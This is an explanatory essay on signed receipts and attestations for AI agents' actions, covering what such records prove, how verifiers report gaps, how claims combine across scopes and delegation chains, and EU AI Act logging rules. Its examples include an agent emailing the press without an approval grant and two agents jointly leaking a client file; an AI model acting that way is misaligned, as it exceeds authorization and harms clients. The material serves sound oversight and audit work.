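Each receipt records one action at the "governed boundary", the point where the operator's software allowed, refused, deferred or sent out an agent's request. A valid receipt establishes that the holder of a certain key issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. The signature covers fields such as the action, the verdict and, if the issuer included it, the policy. Toraman then lists non-claims. A receipt does not establish that:

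- the agent was correct, safe or wise
- the recorded inputs were true or complete
- the policy was adequate
- the agent did nothing outside the boundary
- a named approver authorized this exact action beforehand
- the system that received the request carried it out
- any physical effect occurred

Anyone who breaks the non-claims is not following the draft. For example, an issuer may not present a receipt as evidence of the last three points, and a verifier may not rely on a receipt to return a result that implies them.

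Some of the field values are easy to misread. "HUMAN" is a category of authority and doesn't identify a person. "EXECUTED" means only that the operator's software sent the request or tried to. The approval field holds a plain name, and a receipt still verifies if it names someone who has never held a key instead of the real approver.

The first version of Toraman's abstract, from June 2026, described receipts as records of "what an autonomous agent did" (Toraman). The August version narrowed the claim to what the agent "was recorded as doing". Between the two versions, reviewers on a mailing list found that the phrase "real-world outcome" combined three separate claims without distinguishing them.

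### Authorization, report and effect

The three claims are that a named person authorized this exact action beforehand, that a downstream system reported an outcome, and that the intended physical effect occurred. Suppose a warehouse supervisor, Rivera, approves one move of pallet 12 from bay 3 to bay 7 by 9:15. At 9:05 the agent sends the command, and the operator's software issues a receipt with the verdict EXECUTED. The robot loses power before it starts, and its controller never reports a result. At 9:30 a camera shows pallet 12 still in bay 3.

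| Claim | Evidence it needs | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera authorized this exact move beforehand | Rivera's signed decision and a single-use permission for this attempt | Holds |
| The controller reported an outcome | A statement from the controller with a final status | Fails, because there was no report |
| The pallet reached bay 7 | An identified witness's observation, judged by a test fixed in advance | Fails, because the pallet did not move |

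The receipt is valid regardless. It doesn't even prove that Rivera authorized the move, because it contains only Rivera's name and a time that the issuer chose. The signed decision is better evidence, since it shows that somebody used the key enrolled for Rivera to approve this move. It doesn't show whether Rivera was holding the device or understood what was on the screen. If the agent tried again at 9:10, it would need a new permission.

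One claim could also be true and another false in other cases. If the gripper had slipped, the controller might have reported success because the arm had completed its path, even though the pallet had stayed behind. Toraman therefore doesn't accept readings from a motor or controller as observations of the object. And if an automatic rule had allowed the move, the verdict ALLOWED would be evidence of a policy decision but not of human approval.

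The draft does not define formats for the signed decision, the controller's report or the witness's observation. Until another document defines them, much of this is advice for the people who will design those formats.

### Valid evidence for the wrong question

Suppose an insurer asks whether the pallet reached bay 7, and the warehouse sends the receipt. A clerk may wrongly conclude that the pallet moved if the insurer's software returns "valid", or wrongly suspect a forgery if it returns "invalid".

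Toraman therefore treats validity and sufficiency as separate results. Validity concerns the signature, the format, the receipt's place in the chain and the signer's identity. Sufficiency concerns whether the evidence answers the relying party's question. The insurer should learn that the receipt is valid but insufficient to show physical completion.

The draft names four things a relying party might want: a record of the action, the controller's outcome, proof of physical completion, or an outcome confirmed by an independent organization. A receipt can supply only the record of the action. Even with good camera evidence, a verifier that reports "physical completion proven" must name the policy and the trusted parties that the conclusion depends on.

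### Four kinds of missing answer

When a verifier can't confirm something, Toraman requires it to distinguish four results:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not claimed | The issuer made no claim on this point | The receipt's issuer never claimed that the pallet arrived |
| Not provided | A claim may exist, but the verifier has no acceptable evidence of it | The warehouse has camera footage and has not sent it |
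| Not applicable | The question does not arise | The agent only read a temperature sensor |
| Indeterminate | The evidence does not settle the question | The footage shows a pallet, but nobody can read its label |

Each result calls for a different response. The insurer could ask the warehouse for missing footage, but it would need a clearer image if the label was unreadable, and another source if nobody had ever claimed that the pallet arrived. Software that showed "no" in all four cases would hide these differences and could lead the insurer to treat a missing file as proof that the pallet never moved. Zhao's verdict "undecidable" avoids that error but doesn't distinguish missing evidence from unclear evidence.

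Toraman holds that a failure to authenticate or understand one object must never be treated as a finding about another. The draft's rule that keeps anyone from using a fake checkpoint to accuse a firm is one case of this. Similarly, if a verifier can't read a list of trusted keys, it should report a problem with the list and draw no conclusion about the receipts.

Toraman's own software breaks this rule. Toraman gave the project's five verifiers, each written in a different programming language, a genuine, complete chain of receipts and a checkpoint signed by an attacker. All five reported the chain as TAMPERED. In another test, the chain was again genuine, and the list of trusted keys held the correct key in a newer format. Four of the five verifiers couldn't read the format and reported TAMPERED.

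These mistakes are easy to miss because the verifiers give the same results. The project's standard comparison ran 99 checks between two of them and found no disagreement. But four of the five derive from the same original, so they can share its errors.

### Should every receipt contain a "none"?

Someone on the mailing list proposed the simpler approach of giving every receipt a field such as "physical_completion", with the default value "none". Toraman rejects this for two reasons. Adding a field to a receipt changes its bytes, and so its hash, its signature and its link to the next receipt. And a reader who sees the default can't tell whether the issuer considered the question and claims nothing, or has never heard of it.

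The argument about bytes is about compatibility. Adding the field would leave older receipts unchanged, but current verifiers would reject new ones because the draft forbids unknown fields. That is a good reason to delay the field until the next version of the format, but not to omit it from that version.

The argument about defaults is stronger. For example, *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), another individual draft, requires a field for the cost in euros that a decision prevented, and the issuer must enter 0 if it has not calculated the cost. A reader who finds a 0 can't tell whether the decision saved nothing or nobody calculated the saving. A mandatory field with no default would reduce this problem by making the issuer choose between "not considered" and "considered, no claim", though many software vendors would probably make that choice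 once and not revisit it.

Timing is another reason to prefer Toraman's approach. The operator's software signs the receipt when it sends the command, before the robot moves, so a field for the physical result could only hold "none yet". The result has to go in a later record.

But a "none" could help a reader who has the receipt but not the draft, and who therefore sees EXECUTED with no warning. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), a rival individual draft, requires the record to distinguish a request that the agent sent from a result that somebody observed. Later outcomes, such as a reversal, go into new records. The operator still fills in the field, so a false "observed" remains possible, but an honest record is harder to misread. For Toraman's format, replacing EXECUTED with a word like "SENT" might prevent more mistakes than adding a "none".

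### Limits that follow from the checks

A list of non-claims works only if its writer has foreseen the likely misreadings. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) instead treats a claim as unsupported unless the verifier ran the checks that the claim requires. Each of the paper's "bundles" holds the evidence about one message between agents. In its example, a consultant's agent orders a scan from a laboratory.

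If *P* is the set of checks that a policy requires, *B* is a bundle and *c* is a claim, their definitions amount to this:

- The verifier accepts *B* under *P* if *B* passes every check in *P*.
- *B* supports *c* under *P* if *P* includes every check that *c* needs, and *B* passes them all.

Suppose the policy requires checks of the sender's signature and of the log, and the bundle passes both. The verifier's acceptance then supports the claim that the consultant's agent signed the order and that the order is in the log. It does not support the claim that the laboratory received the order, because that requires a receipt signed by the laboratory. Even if the bundle contains such a receipt, acceptance does not support the claim, because the policy did not require anyone to check the receipt. A valid receipt would still not show that the laboratory did the scan.

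An "accepted" result means little without the name of the policy the verifier applied. In the prototype, several checks are off unless the reviewer turns them on, and the verifier does not compare the policy in use with the one recorded at the time. Alshammari and Bahsi leave the organizations to preserve the policy they agreed on, and warn that acceptance under a weaker policy doesn't show that the event complied with the original one.

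Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, labels each claim with its grounds, using four types adapted from classical Indian philosophy:

- Measurement: the verifier fetches the original record and compares the values.
- Inference: the verifier repeats the reasoning from the stated premises.
- Analogy: the verifier recalculates the similarity to a reference case.
- Citation: the verifier fetches the source and checks the quotation.

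An attestation can label each claim as a measurement or an inference. "Pallet 12 is in bay 7" is a measurement if a barcode reader in bay 7 detected the pallet, or an inference if it is based only on the arm having completed its path. An insurer would trust the measurement more, and the label shows the insurer which kind of claim it is reading.

The result can be "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable", but "verified" may mean less than it seems to. A verified citation shows that the source contains the quoted words, but the source may be wrong. If an analogy comes without a similarity score, "verified" means only that the calculation ran. Kadaboina advises regulated users to reject such results and suggests that a later version could give them a separate name. When a language model checks an inference, an auditor who repeats the check may get a different verdict.

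### Do stated limits help anyone?

One objection to stating limits is that readers skip them or, like investors who see only a "SOC 2" label, never receive them. The non-claims in Toraman's draft are easy to miss because they appear in a 97-page document and not in the receipts.

Issuers can also use disclaimers to try to avoid liability. A firm that knowingly recorded false inputs could argue that it never claimed in its receipts that the inputs were true. Disclaimers limit what readers can infer, but they shouldn't settle who is liable, and a client can separately require accurate records by contract. It would also help if issuers separated what no receipt could show, such as whether an approver understood the request, from what they could have checked but didn't. They should explain why they left those items unchecked.

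Long lists create a different problem, because readers may overlook the exclusion that matters. Chueayen makes such a list more useful by pairing most of the gaps with evidence that could fill them. For example, the list directs readers who need to confirm that the issuer left out no decisions to a record produced by someone other than the issuer. An issuer can also put the most important limit first. A draft about logging the requests that AI systems refuse, posted on the IETF's mailing list, states near the start that it covers logged refusals and can't prove that the system produced nothing outside the log.

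People may not need to read the limits if software can enforce them, which is the best reply to all three objections. The insurer's software could require proof of physical completion and reject a receipt offered in its place, however long the list of exclusions was.

Alshammari and Bahsi tested part of this idea by putting valid evidence in the wrong place, for example by attaching a permission for one message to another. Their verifier rejected 240 of 250 such combinations. As they had predicted, it accepted the other ten, which were misplaced permissions under a policy that did not check permissions. It also accepted all 50 attempts to substitute a different valid result from the same case and examination, and all 50 in a follow-up. After they made each claim include a signed reference to the exact earlier result, a corrected verifier rejected all 200 wrong references. They reused a small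 set of synthetic cases, so these figures don't give an error rate for real disputes.

The tests concern evidence from the wrong context. The insurer's problem, which seems to be untested, is evidence that concerns the right action but doesn't establish what the insurer needs to know. Toraman plans test cases for this problem, such as a controller reporting success without any physical evidence, but most don't exist yet. The current verifiers also miss simpler contradictions. All five accepted a critical wire transfer receipt marked as both a simulation and a real execution.

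Even good software would depend on the clerk to ask the right question. A clerk who wants an approval could ask only whether the receipt is valid. Nobody seems to have tested whether automatic refusals reduce people's mistakes.

### A model attestation

A short attestation can state its most important assumption in the result, where a reader is least likely to miss it. Suppose an assessor signs the statement below on the morning of 6 March, a few hours before doc-agent emails the press. The email would not make the statement false, because the period it covers ends on 5 March.

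| Field | Statement |
|---|---|
| Subject and version | doc-agent 2.4.1; the hash of its software and settings is in the signed file |
| Period | 1 to 5 March 2026; the client chose these dates on 20 February |
| Method | We matched every external email with an attachment in the mail gateway's log to a grant, under policy P-7, version 3. We also confirmed that the agent had no other way to send email. |
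| Result | Supported, provided that the firm's staff did not alter the gateway's log or the grant log. All 212 emails had a valid grant. |
| Exclusions | Outside copies of the logs: not provided. Emails without attachments, of which the agent sent 340: not claimed. Whether approvers read the attachments: not claimed. |
| Expiry | 31 March 2026, or as soon as the firm changes the agent's software, its settings or P-7. After that, do not use this statement as evidence about the current agent. |

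## When can several narrow claims be combined into a broader one?

The assessor found that all 212 emails from 1 to 5 March had a grant, but this holds only if the firm's staff did not alter the mail gateway's log or the grant log. Suppose an archiving company received a checkpoint of both logs every hour and signs a second statement that the logs the assessor read match those checkpoints. Together, the two statements support a stronger result, that all 212 emails had a grant provided nobody altered an entry in the hour or less before its first checkpoint.

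A client can combine claims in this way if five conditions hold. Any of them can fail even if both signatures are valid.

- The claims concern the same agent version and the same actions. They don't if the archive's checkpoints came from a test copy of the gateway.
- Their scopes overlap. If the archive started work on 4 March, the combined result covers only two days.
- Another claim meets each assumption, or the assumption stays in the result. The archive may have assumed that the firm sent it the live logs, which nobody checked.
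- Every claim was valid for the period in question. The archive might withdraw its statement after learning that a thief had its signing key.
- The sources are independent enough. An archive that the firm owns adds little, because the same managers could instruct both teams.

### Matching the agent and the action

Two statements about "doc-agent" may concern different software, so each should include the hash of the agent's software and settings. Statements about a single action need a shared identifier. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a system in which an agent declares an action before taking it and receives an identifier. Independent checkers, each with its own key, then sign that identifier together with their findings and an expiry time. If somebody presents the approval of one email as evidence about another, the system rejects it because the identifiers differ.

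Organizations without a common system can compute an identifier from the action itself, for example by hashing the recipient and the attachment. Toraman has published a method for this in a companion draft. Everyone has to format the fields identically, or the hashes won't match. For instance, Toraman's receipts have an optional field for information about undoing an action. A reader would take a missing field to mean much the same as one filled with "null", but the two produce different hashes.

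For this reason, Toraman wants each identifier to come with the name of the method that produced it. A verifier that doesn't recognize the method should report that the records haven't been shown to concern the same action, not that they concern different actions. In a trial reported on an IETF mailing list in July 2026, a test case that should have matched came back "indeterminate" because the software had no reference values for the method. Toraman considers that the right result.

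Even a perfect match adds nothing to the content of either record. As Toraman puts it, "Correlation is not attestation." If the harness's record of the press email includes a claim that a person approved it, and the gateway's record has the same identifier, the client knows that both records are about the same email, but the harness's claim is still the only support for the approval.

The strength of each piece of evidence also matters. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes one certificate per action, which gathers the approvals, the records from the software that ran the agent, and references to any attestations. The certificate labels each approval by whether it could have stopped the action. A "pre-execution gate" could have stopped it, while "observe only" means the evidence arrived afterwards. Without such labels, a combined record could make an approval that an email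 had to wait for look the same as a note added the next morning.

### Overlapping scopes

Suppose the client has two claims about the firm's agent:

| | Finding | Version | Actions | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | The gateway logged each action | 2.4.1 | Emails with attachments | 1–31 March |
| Claim 2 | A person approved each action beforehand | 2.4.0 and 2.4.1 | All tool calls | 10–20 March |
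| Both | The gateway logged each action, and a person approved it beforehand | 2.4.1 | Emails with attachments | 10–20 March |

An email is one kind of tool call, so the last row uses the narrower category. In general, if finding *P*₁ holds for every action in scope *S*₁, and *P*₂ for every action in *S*₂, then the two are known to hold together only for the actions in both scopes, *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂.

The agent emailed the press on 6 March, so claim 1 covers the email but claim 2 does not. A marketplace that took the widest entry from each column would advertise that a person had approved every tool call in March, including an email that had no grant.

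Narrow claims can be combined into a broader one only when they share the same finding. If one auditor establishes that every email from 1 to 15 March met the firm's email policy, P-7, and another establishes the same for 16 to 31 March, the two claims together cover the whole month. Both auditors must have used the same version of P-7, and the second period must start exactly when the first ends. If the first auditor's dates are in Greenwich time and the second's are in Los Angeles time, neither audit covers the seven hours between the two periods.

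A combined claim can also be true only because it covers no actions. If the firm had switched version 2.4.1 off from 10 to 20 March, the last row of the table would be true but would cover zero emails. A combined claim should therefore include the number of actions it covers.

### Assumptions that other claims have to meet

Engineers who verify large systems piece by piece often use assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component gets a contract that states an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about what it will do if the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that guarantees it will issue refunds only within the authorized limit, assuming a policy service supplies valid information about the limit.

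To extend the example, let the policy service guarantee valid information as long as the finance department keeps its records current. The two contracts then combine. If *A* stands for an assumption and *G* for a guarantee, with 1 for the agent and 2 for the service:

*A*₂ ⇒ *G*₂, *G*₂ ⇒ *A*₁, and *A*₁ ⇒ *G*₁, so *A*₂ ⇒ *G*₁

Refunds stay within the limit as long as finance keeps its records current. This assumption about the finance department replaces the agent's assumption, and the combined claim has to include it.

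Contracts also help locate the source of a failure. If finance forgets to lower a limit from $500 to $100 and the agent refunds $300, the agent has kept its contract and finance is at fault. The software in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision* checks an agent's tool calls against contracts while the agent runs. One of its verdicts, "ACTIVE", means that neither the assumption nor the guarantee has permanently failed so far. The agent may still have a required step to complete, so an auditor shouldn't read "ACTIVE" as "fulfilled".

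Contracts that depend on each other may guarantee nothing. For example, the harness's vendor might promise that the harness will forward only approved emails as long as the gateway rejects unapproved ones, while the IT department promises that the gateway will deliver only approved emails as long as the harness forwards no others. If neither system checks anything, unapproved emails go out but neither promise is broken, because neither condition was met. The simplest remedy is for the vendor or the IT department to make its promise unconditional.

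Language models are hard to fit into contracts because their outputs vary. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey, recommends research on contracts between agents but calls this variability an open challenge. It found no study with a general method for verifying arbitrary systems of agents from their parts.

### Claims that were valid at different times

A client who reviews an agent's action months later needs to know which claims were valid when the agent acted. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, propose that a verifier record a claim's status both at the time of the action and at the time of inspection. Revoking a permission on 8 March doesn't by itself invalidate an email sent under it on 6 March. But if the firm revoked the permission because a thief had been using it since 5 March, the thief may have sent the email. Li and Xia therefore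 want the policy to state in advance how a revocation affects earlier actions.

Two claims can be valid for periods that don't overlap. If a test result for version 2.4.1 expired on 9 March and the approval system's certificate took effect on 12 March, the two never covered the same action.

### How errors add up

Combining claims also combines their chances of being wrong. Suppose a conclusion needs five claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong depends on how the errors are related:

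| Relationship between the errors | Chance that at least one claim is wrong |
|---|---|
| No two claims are ever wrong at once | 5 × 2% = 10% |
| The errors are independent | 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% |
| All five claims are wrong together or not at all | 2% |

If a conclusion depends on five claims, each with a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%. A client can rely on this limit without knowing how the claims' errors are related. To keep the limit at 2%, each claim would need an error rate of no more than 0.4%. If a conclusion depends on 50 independent claims with a 2% error rate each, the chance that at least one is false is about 64%.

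Shared errors are a serious problem when several sources are supposed to confirm the same claim, even though they look harmless in this table. Suppose five sources report that a person approved an email, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. If all five copied the same log, the chance is 2%, the same as with one source. If a shared log causes half of each source's errors, the chance can't fall below 1%, however many sources the client adds.

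### Agreement between related sources

Systems that score trust can overlook this. In *NostrAgent* (2026), agents sign statements that they trust one another's abilities, with a confidence *w* between 0 and 1. A path from one agent to another may pass through several intermediaries. The score treats every path as independent evidence:

trust = 1 − ∏ (1 − *d*^*n* × ∏ *w*)

Here *n* is the number of steps in a path, and *d* is a discount for each step, normally 0.5. A path with two steps at 0.9 confidence contributes 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.20. Four such paths give a score of 0.60. But if the four intermediaries all read the same test report, the client has only one piece of evidence, and 0.20 would be a fairer score. *NostrAgent* acknowledges that it assumes independence and calculates a limit on the resulting error.

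Toraman's five receipt verifiers, most of which share an origin, made the same mistakes. All five accepted the contradictory wire transfer receipt and four other defective ones, including one dated the 45th day of the 13th month. A client who ran all five and counted each result as a separate vote would have been no safer than one who ran a single verifier.

For signed records, Toraman's draft proposes five grades of relationship between the signers:

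| Relationship | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Same signing key | One key signed both records | The harness signs the request and the result |
| Same administrative party | Different keys in one administrative registry | The IT department manages the keys of two gateways |
| Separate role, same organization | Different authorized purposes within one organization | The firm's gateway and its authorization server |
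| Independent organization | Different organizations, as established from the verifier's own configuration | The firm's harness and an outside email provider |
| Unknown | The configuration does not establish a relationship | A key that the verifier knows nothing else about |

The verifier checks whether the party that signed the outcome report also requested or approved the action. A report signed by the requester isn't independent evidence, even if the approver had nothing to do with it. The verifier also has to compare the keys, because a dishonest firm could register one key under two names. A signer's own claim to be independent isn't evidence, so the verifier has to work out the relationship itself.

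These grades are advisory in the draft, and none of Toraman's verifiers can establish the "independent organization" grade. Even that grade wouldn't rule out shared errors, because two unrelated audit firms may have read the same harness log or used the same language model to read it. The client needs to know who employs each source and what evidence that source examined.

### Joining proofs and joining meanings

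Software developers, cryptographers and accountants each have methods for replacing many checks with one document. These methods differ in how much they reveal about the individual checks.

In SLSA's *Verification summary* format, a trusted verifier checks a program's attestations against a policy and signs a single result, "PASSED" or "FAILED". This helps because few organizations can check everything themselves, and suppliers may want to keep their build process confidential. But the verifier doesn't have to list the attestations it checked, so a user may be unable to repeat the check.

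The format is more precise about the components that a program depends on. In SLSA's sample summary, a program passes at Build Level 3, the higher level of build security that TanStack's packages lacked. Only five of its 13 dependencies reach that level, while seven are at Level 2 and one is at Level 1. The summary lists these counts separately from the program's result, so readers can see that some dependencies are weaker. A missing dependency field means that the verifier makes no claim about dependencies, while an empty one means that the program has none. A summary for an agent could report on its model, tools and outside services in the same way.

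Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, combine the proofs themselves. If *A*(*S*) is a proof for a set of components *S*, they want an operation ⊕ such that:

*A*(*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) = *A*(*S*₁) ⊕ *A*(*S*₂)

A combined proof for a language model system might cover its hardware, software environment, libraries and weights. When one of these changes, the operator could update the proof without attesting everything again. Sun and Evans suggest building the proof from Merkle trees, multi-signatures (which merge several signatures into one) or accumulators (which keep the proof the same size however many components it covers).

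They also want the result not to depend on the order of the components. An ordinary Merkle tree doesn't seem to give both properties. With three components, H(H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ *c*) differs from H(*a* ‖ H(*b* ‖ *c*)), so the root depends on which two were joined first. Sorting the components fixes the order, but then nobody can compute the new root from the two old roots alone.

Any combined proof of this kind shows only that certain components or statements belong to a set and that nobody has changed them, not that they fit together. Someone could combine the statements "version 2.4.0 passed the email test", "version 2.4.1 is running" and "version 2.4.1 failed the email test", and the proof would verify. A client who saw only a valid proof about doc-agent's test and deployment might wrongly conclude that the running version had passed.

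Sun and Evans define a property called "transitivity", under which a valid proof for a larger system implies a valid proof for the smaller system it grew from. Clients usually want to reason in the other direction, inferring that the whole system is sound because its parts are.

Accountants have dealt with this problem for years in SOC reports, which cover a company's controls. Many companies depend on subcontractors, and a report can treat these in two ways:

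- Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the subcontractor does and which controls the company expects it to have, but the auditor doesn't test those controls.
- Under the inclusive method, the description covers the subcontractor's relevant controls and the auditor tests them too. The subcontractor has to cooperate and make its own written statement.

If the firm rents its model from a provider, a carve-out report might cover the harness and the email policy but leave out the provider's controls. The client would then need the provider's own report, and would have to check that it covers the same service, an overlapping period, and the controls that the firm's report assumes. This is an informal version of assume-guarantee reasoning. An inclusive report, which also covers the provider's controls, would save the client that work, but a large model provider has little reason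 to admit every customer's auditor.

A carve-out with a precise list of assumptions is probably the most practical of these methods for agents, because the client can see what is still missing. Combined proofs can keep the documents intact and compact, but someone still has to compare their scopes.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

A system can be unsafe even when every claim about its parts is true. A firm might have one agent that can read client files but can't contact outsiders, and another that can email outsiders but can't open client files. Each passes a test of whether it can leak a client's file on its own. But if the first agent can pass text to the second, together they can leak one.

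Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that this can happen in a simple model. Let cl(*X*) be everything that a system can do if it starts with the capabilities in *X*. Let *r* be reading files, *e* emailing outsiders and *f* the forbidden leak, which becomes possible only when *r* and *e* are both present. Then:

- cl({*r*}) = {*r*}
- cl({*e*}) = {*e*}
- cl({*r*, *e*}) = {*r*, *e*, *f*}

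Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations of permissions for decades. In a sample of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests such dependencies are common in agents' work, but doesn't show that any of those tasks were unsafe.

Spera also writes that better components can't fix the problem. This is true in the model, where agents pool all their capabilities when they join. A real firm could block the first agent from passing text to the second. But that block is a property of the connection, so an attestation about either agent alone wouldn't cover it.

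Contracts that state their assumptions could expose the gap. An accurate contract for the second agent would state that it never emails client text as long as nobody gives it any. Whoever combined the contracts would see that the first agent's contract doesn't rule out giving client text to the second. This works only if the contract's writer thought of the assumption.

Other failures come from how agents interact. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that changing the order in which models contribute can change a group's answer, and that early judgments can spread through the group whether or not they are right. An attestation about a group of agents should therefore specify how they were connected and in what order they acted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies to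 test agents together even if each has been evaluated as safe, and to test across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

### "A checked B, and B checked C"

Suppose doc-agent sends a contract to a translation company's agent, which passes part of it to a subcontractor's agent. The firm has checked the translation company's agent, and the translation company has checked the subcontractor's. The client wants to know whether the subcontractor's agent can be trusted with the file.

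The two checks alone don't answer this. The translation company may have tested whether the subcontractor's agent translates accurately, while the client cares whether the agent deletes files afterwards. The test may also be a year old. And if the firm confirmed only that the translation company's agent was running known software, it learned nothing about how well that company judges others.

The client's inference could work if the translation company had checked the property the client cares about on the version now in use, the firm had good evidence that the company performs such checks reliably, and the client had agreed to let the firm and the company decide on its behalf.

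Forough and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey of hardware attestation for agents. They write that trust in C depends on what the claims mean, how the parties delegated the work, and whether any intermediary has authority to attest for others. Current systems mostly let one verifier check one enclave. As of May 2026, they knew of no complete method for efficiently verifying a chain of agents while covering the software that ran, the origin of the results, freshness, revocation and the limits of each delegation.

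Combining narrow claims is difficult partly because information is lost as a task passes between agents and tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a lead agent that summarizes the user's task and gives another agent only part of it. That agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can confirm which software is calling, but not whether the call serves the user's request.

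Listing everyone in the delegation chain helps, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that it doesn't narrow anyone's authority. OAuth tokens can already list a series of parties acting for one another. The translation agent could appear correctly in such a list and still have permission to read every file in the folder. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) suggests setting a limit, *K*, on how many times a permission can be passed on. With *K* = 0, the translation company couldn't involve a subcontractor. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes another option, requiring a new proof at every step. This leaves a record of each handover, but each proof adds delay.

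Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, have since solved a narrower part of the problem, which is to establish which company released an output and whether each company in the chain delegated the work to the next. In a simple chain, the subcontractor signs a record that names the translation company as its client. A thief with the subcontractor's key could name any company as the client. Liu and Yu therefore require both companies to sign the same description of the handover, so the thief would also need the translation company's key. Each record also states how many steps came before it, which reveals any that are missing.

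In tests of 27,000 altered chains across this jointly signed design and two simpler ones, the verifiers accepted none. This shows that the software applies its rules to the listed attacks, but it doesn't rule out other attacks. When the attacker had the subcontractor's key, the two simpler designs accepted a false client, while the jointly signed one rejected it. In a small working system with a language model, the joint signatures raised the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds. The three services in that system ran on one computer, so the test didn't involve separate organizations.

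Joint signatures show that the translation company agreed to use the subcontractor's agent, but not that it checked the agent or that the firm's policy allowed the handover. The design requires the delegating company to be online to sign, and it doesn't guarantee up-to-date information about revoked permissions. Two companies that collude can still invent a handover.

The larger problem of responsibility across chains of delegating agents is still open, and Zhao left it to future work in October 2026. Until somebody solves it, a client with confidential files would do better to ask for evidence about the subcontractor directly, or to forbid the translation company from passing the files on.

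### Reports that disagree

Two reports can seem to conflict when they are about different things. The agent's log may show a click while the authorization server shows no grant for the press email, and both records may be accurate. Similarly, a report that version 2.4.0 passed a test doesn't conflict with a report that version 2.4.1 failed one.

Hillier (2026) tries to separate such cases in *Attestation Reconciliation Protocol*, a draft with no official standing. The protocol is mainly for comparing claims with government records such as company registers and sanctions lists. In the first version, which the IETF (2026) posted in May, a source that doesn't confirm a claim can give a reason from a fixed list, which includes mismatched identity, mismatched dates, and a missing record. Mismatched dates might mean only that the scopes don't overlap.

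Some conflicts are real. Suppose five sources report on whether a warehouse robot moved pallet 12 to bay 7. The robot's controller reports success, and so do a dashboard and a stock system that both copy the controller. A camera shows the pallet still in bay 3, and a worker has seen it there. Hillier's draft lets the user choose how to combine the answers, and the choice decides the result:

- If every source must agree, the move is not confirmed.
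- If one source is enough, it is confirmed.
- If three sources are enough, it is confirmed, although all three answers come from the controller.
- If two different classes of source must agree, it is not confirmed, as long as the user has put the controller and its two copies in the same class.

The combined output is tied to a hash of the policy version, which helps a later reader find out which rule the user applied.

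If a controller reports success and a witness reports that nothing moved, Toraman's draft treats the conflict as a separate result that includes both claims, though it doesn't yet define a code for it. Li and Xia similarly propose a conceptual design in which each organization can add statements to a shared record without overwriting anyone else's. A correction has to identify the statement it disputes. They haven't built or tested the design.

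Some systems leave little room for disagreement. *NostrAgent* allows only positive statements, to keep agents from attacking one another's reputations. A checker that finds a fault can lower its confidence or withdraw its earlier statement, but can't warn others about the fault.

Li and Xia also warn of "evidence laundering", in which a compromised system puts false evidence into a correctly signed and formatted record, and others then treat that evidence as established. If the dashboard and the stock system both sign the controller's mistaken report, an insurer may count three separate confirmations. Keeping the camera's conflicting report in the record at least gives the insurer a reason to look further.

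The insurer still has to decide whether to pay, and the policy should specify in advance what happens when reports conflict. The possible responses Li and Xia list include refusing, isolating the affected action, and referring the dispute to someone else. The insurer could hold the payment until somebody scans the pallet in bay 3.

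## What do current laws and draft standards ask of agent records?

A firm and its client can agree by contract on which records to keep and what happens when those records conflict. Without such a contract, the client depends on whatever records the law or a technical standard requires. The EU's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs starting in December 2027, but it covers only certain agents.

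### The EU AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, so it has no such list for an agent that sends emails. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a proposed log format, summarizes the biometric list, which includes the times of each use, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

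Three other articles affect what a firm has to keep or do:

- Article 14: The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.
- Article 19: The provider, which develops the system, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26: The deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months.

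Six months may be too short for a dispute. If these duties had applied to the press email of 6 March, the firm could have deleted its log in September, and a client who learned of the email in November would have been too late. Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least 12 months, which would also meet the payment card industry's minimum. The duty covers only logs under the firm's control, so it doesn't require the firm to have anyone else keep a record.

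Logs are also poor evidence of the oversight that Article 14 requires. Zhao points out that a logged confirmation doesn't show whether the overseer understood the system's limitations or was aware of automation bias. Training records or interviews might be better evidence.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but doc-agent, which summarizes and emails documents, probably isn't. If the firm started using doc-agent to assess job applications, the duties could apply even though the software was the same. (The Act exempts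 some Annex III systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks, but not if they profile people.)

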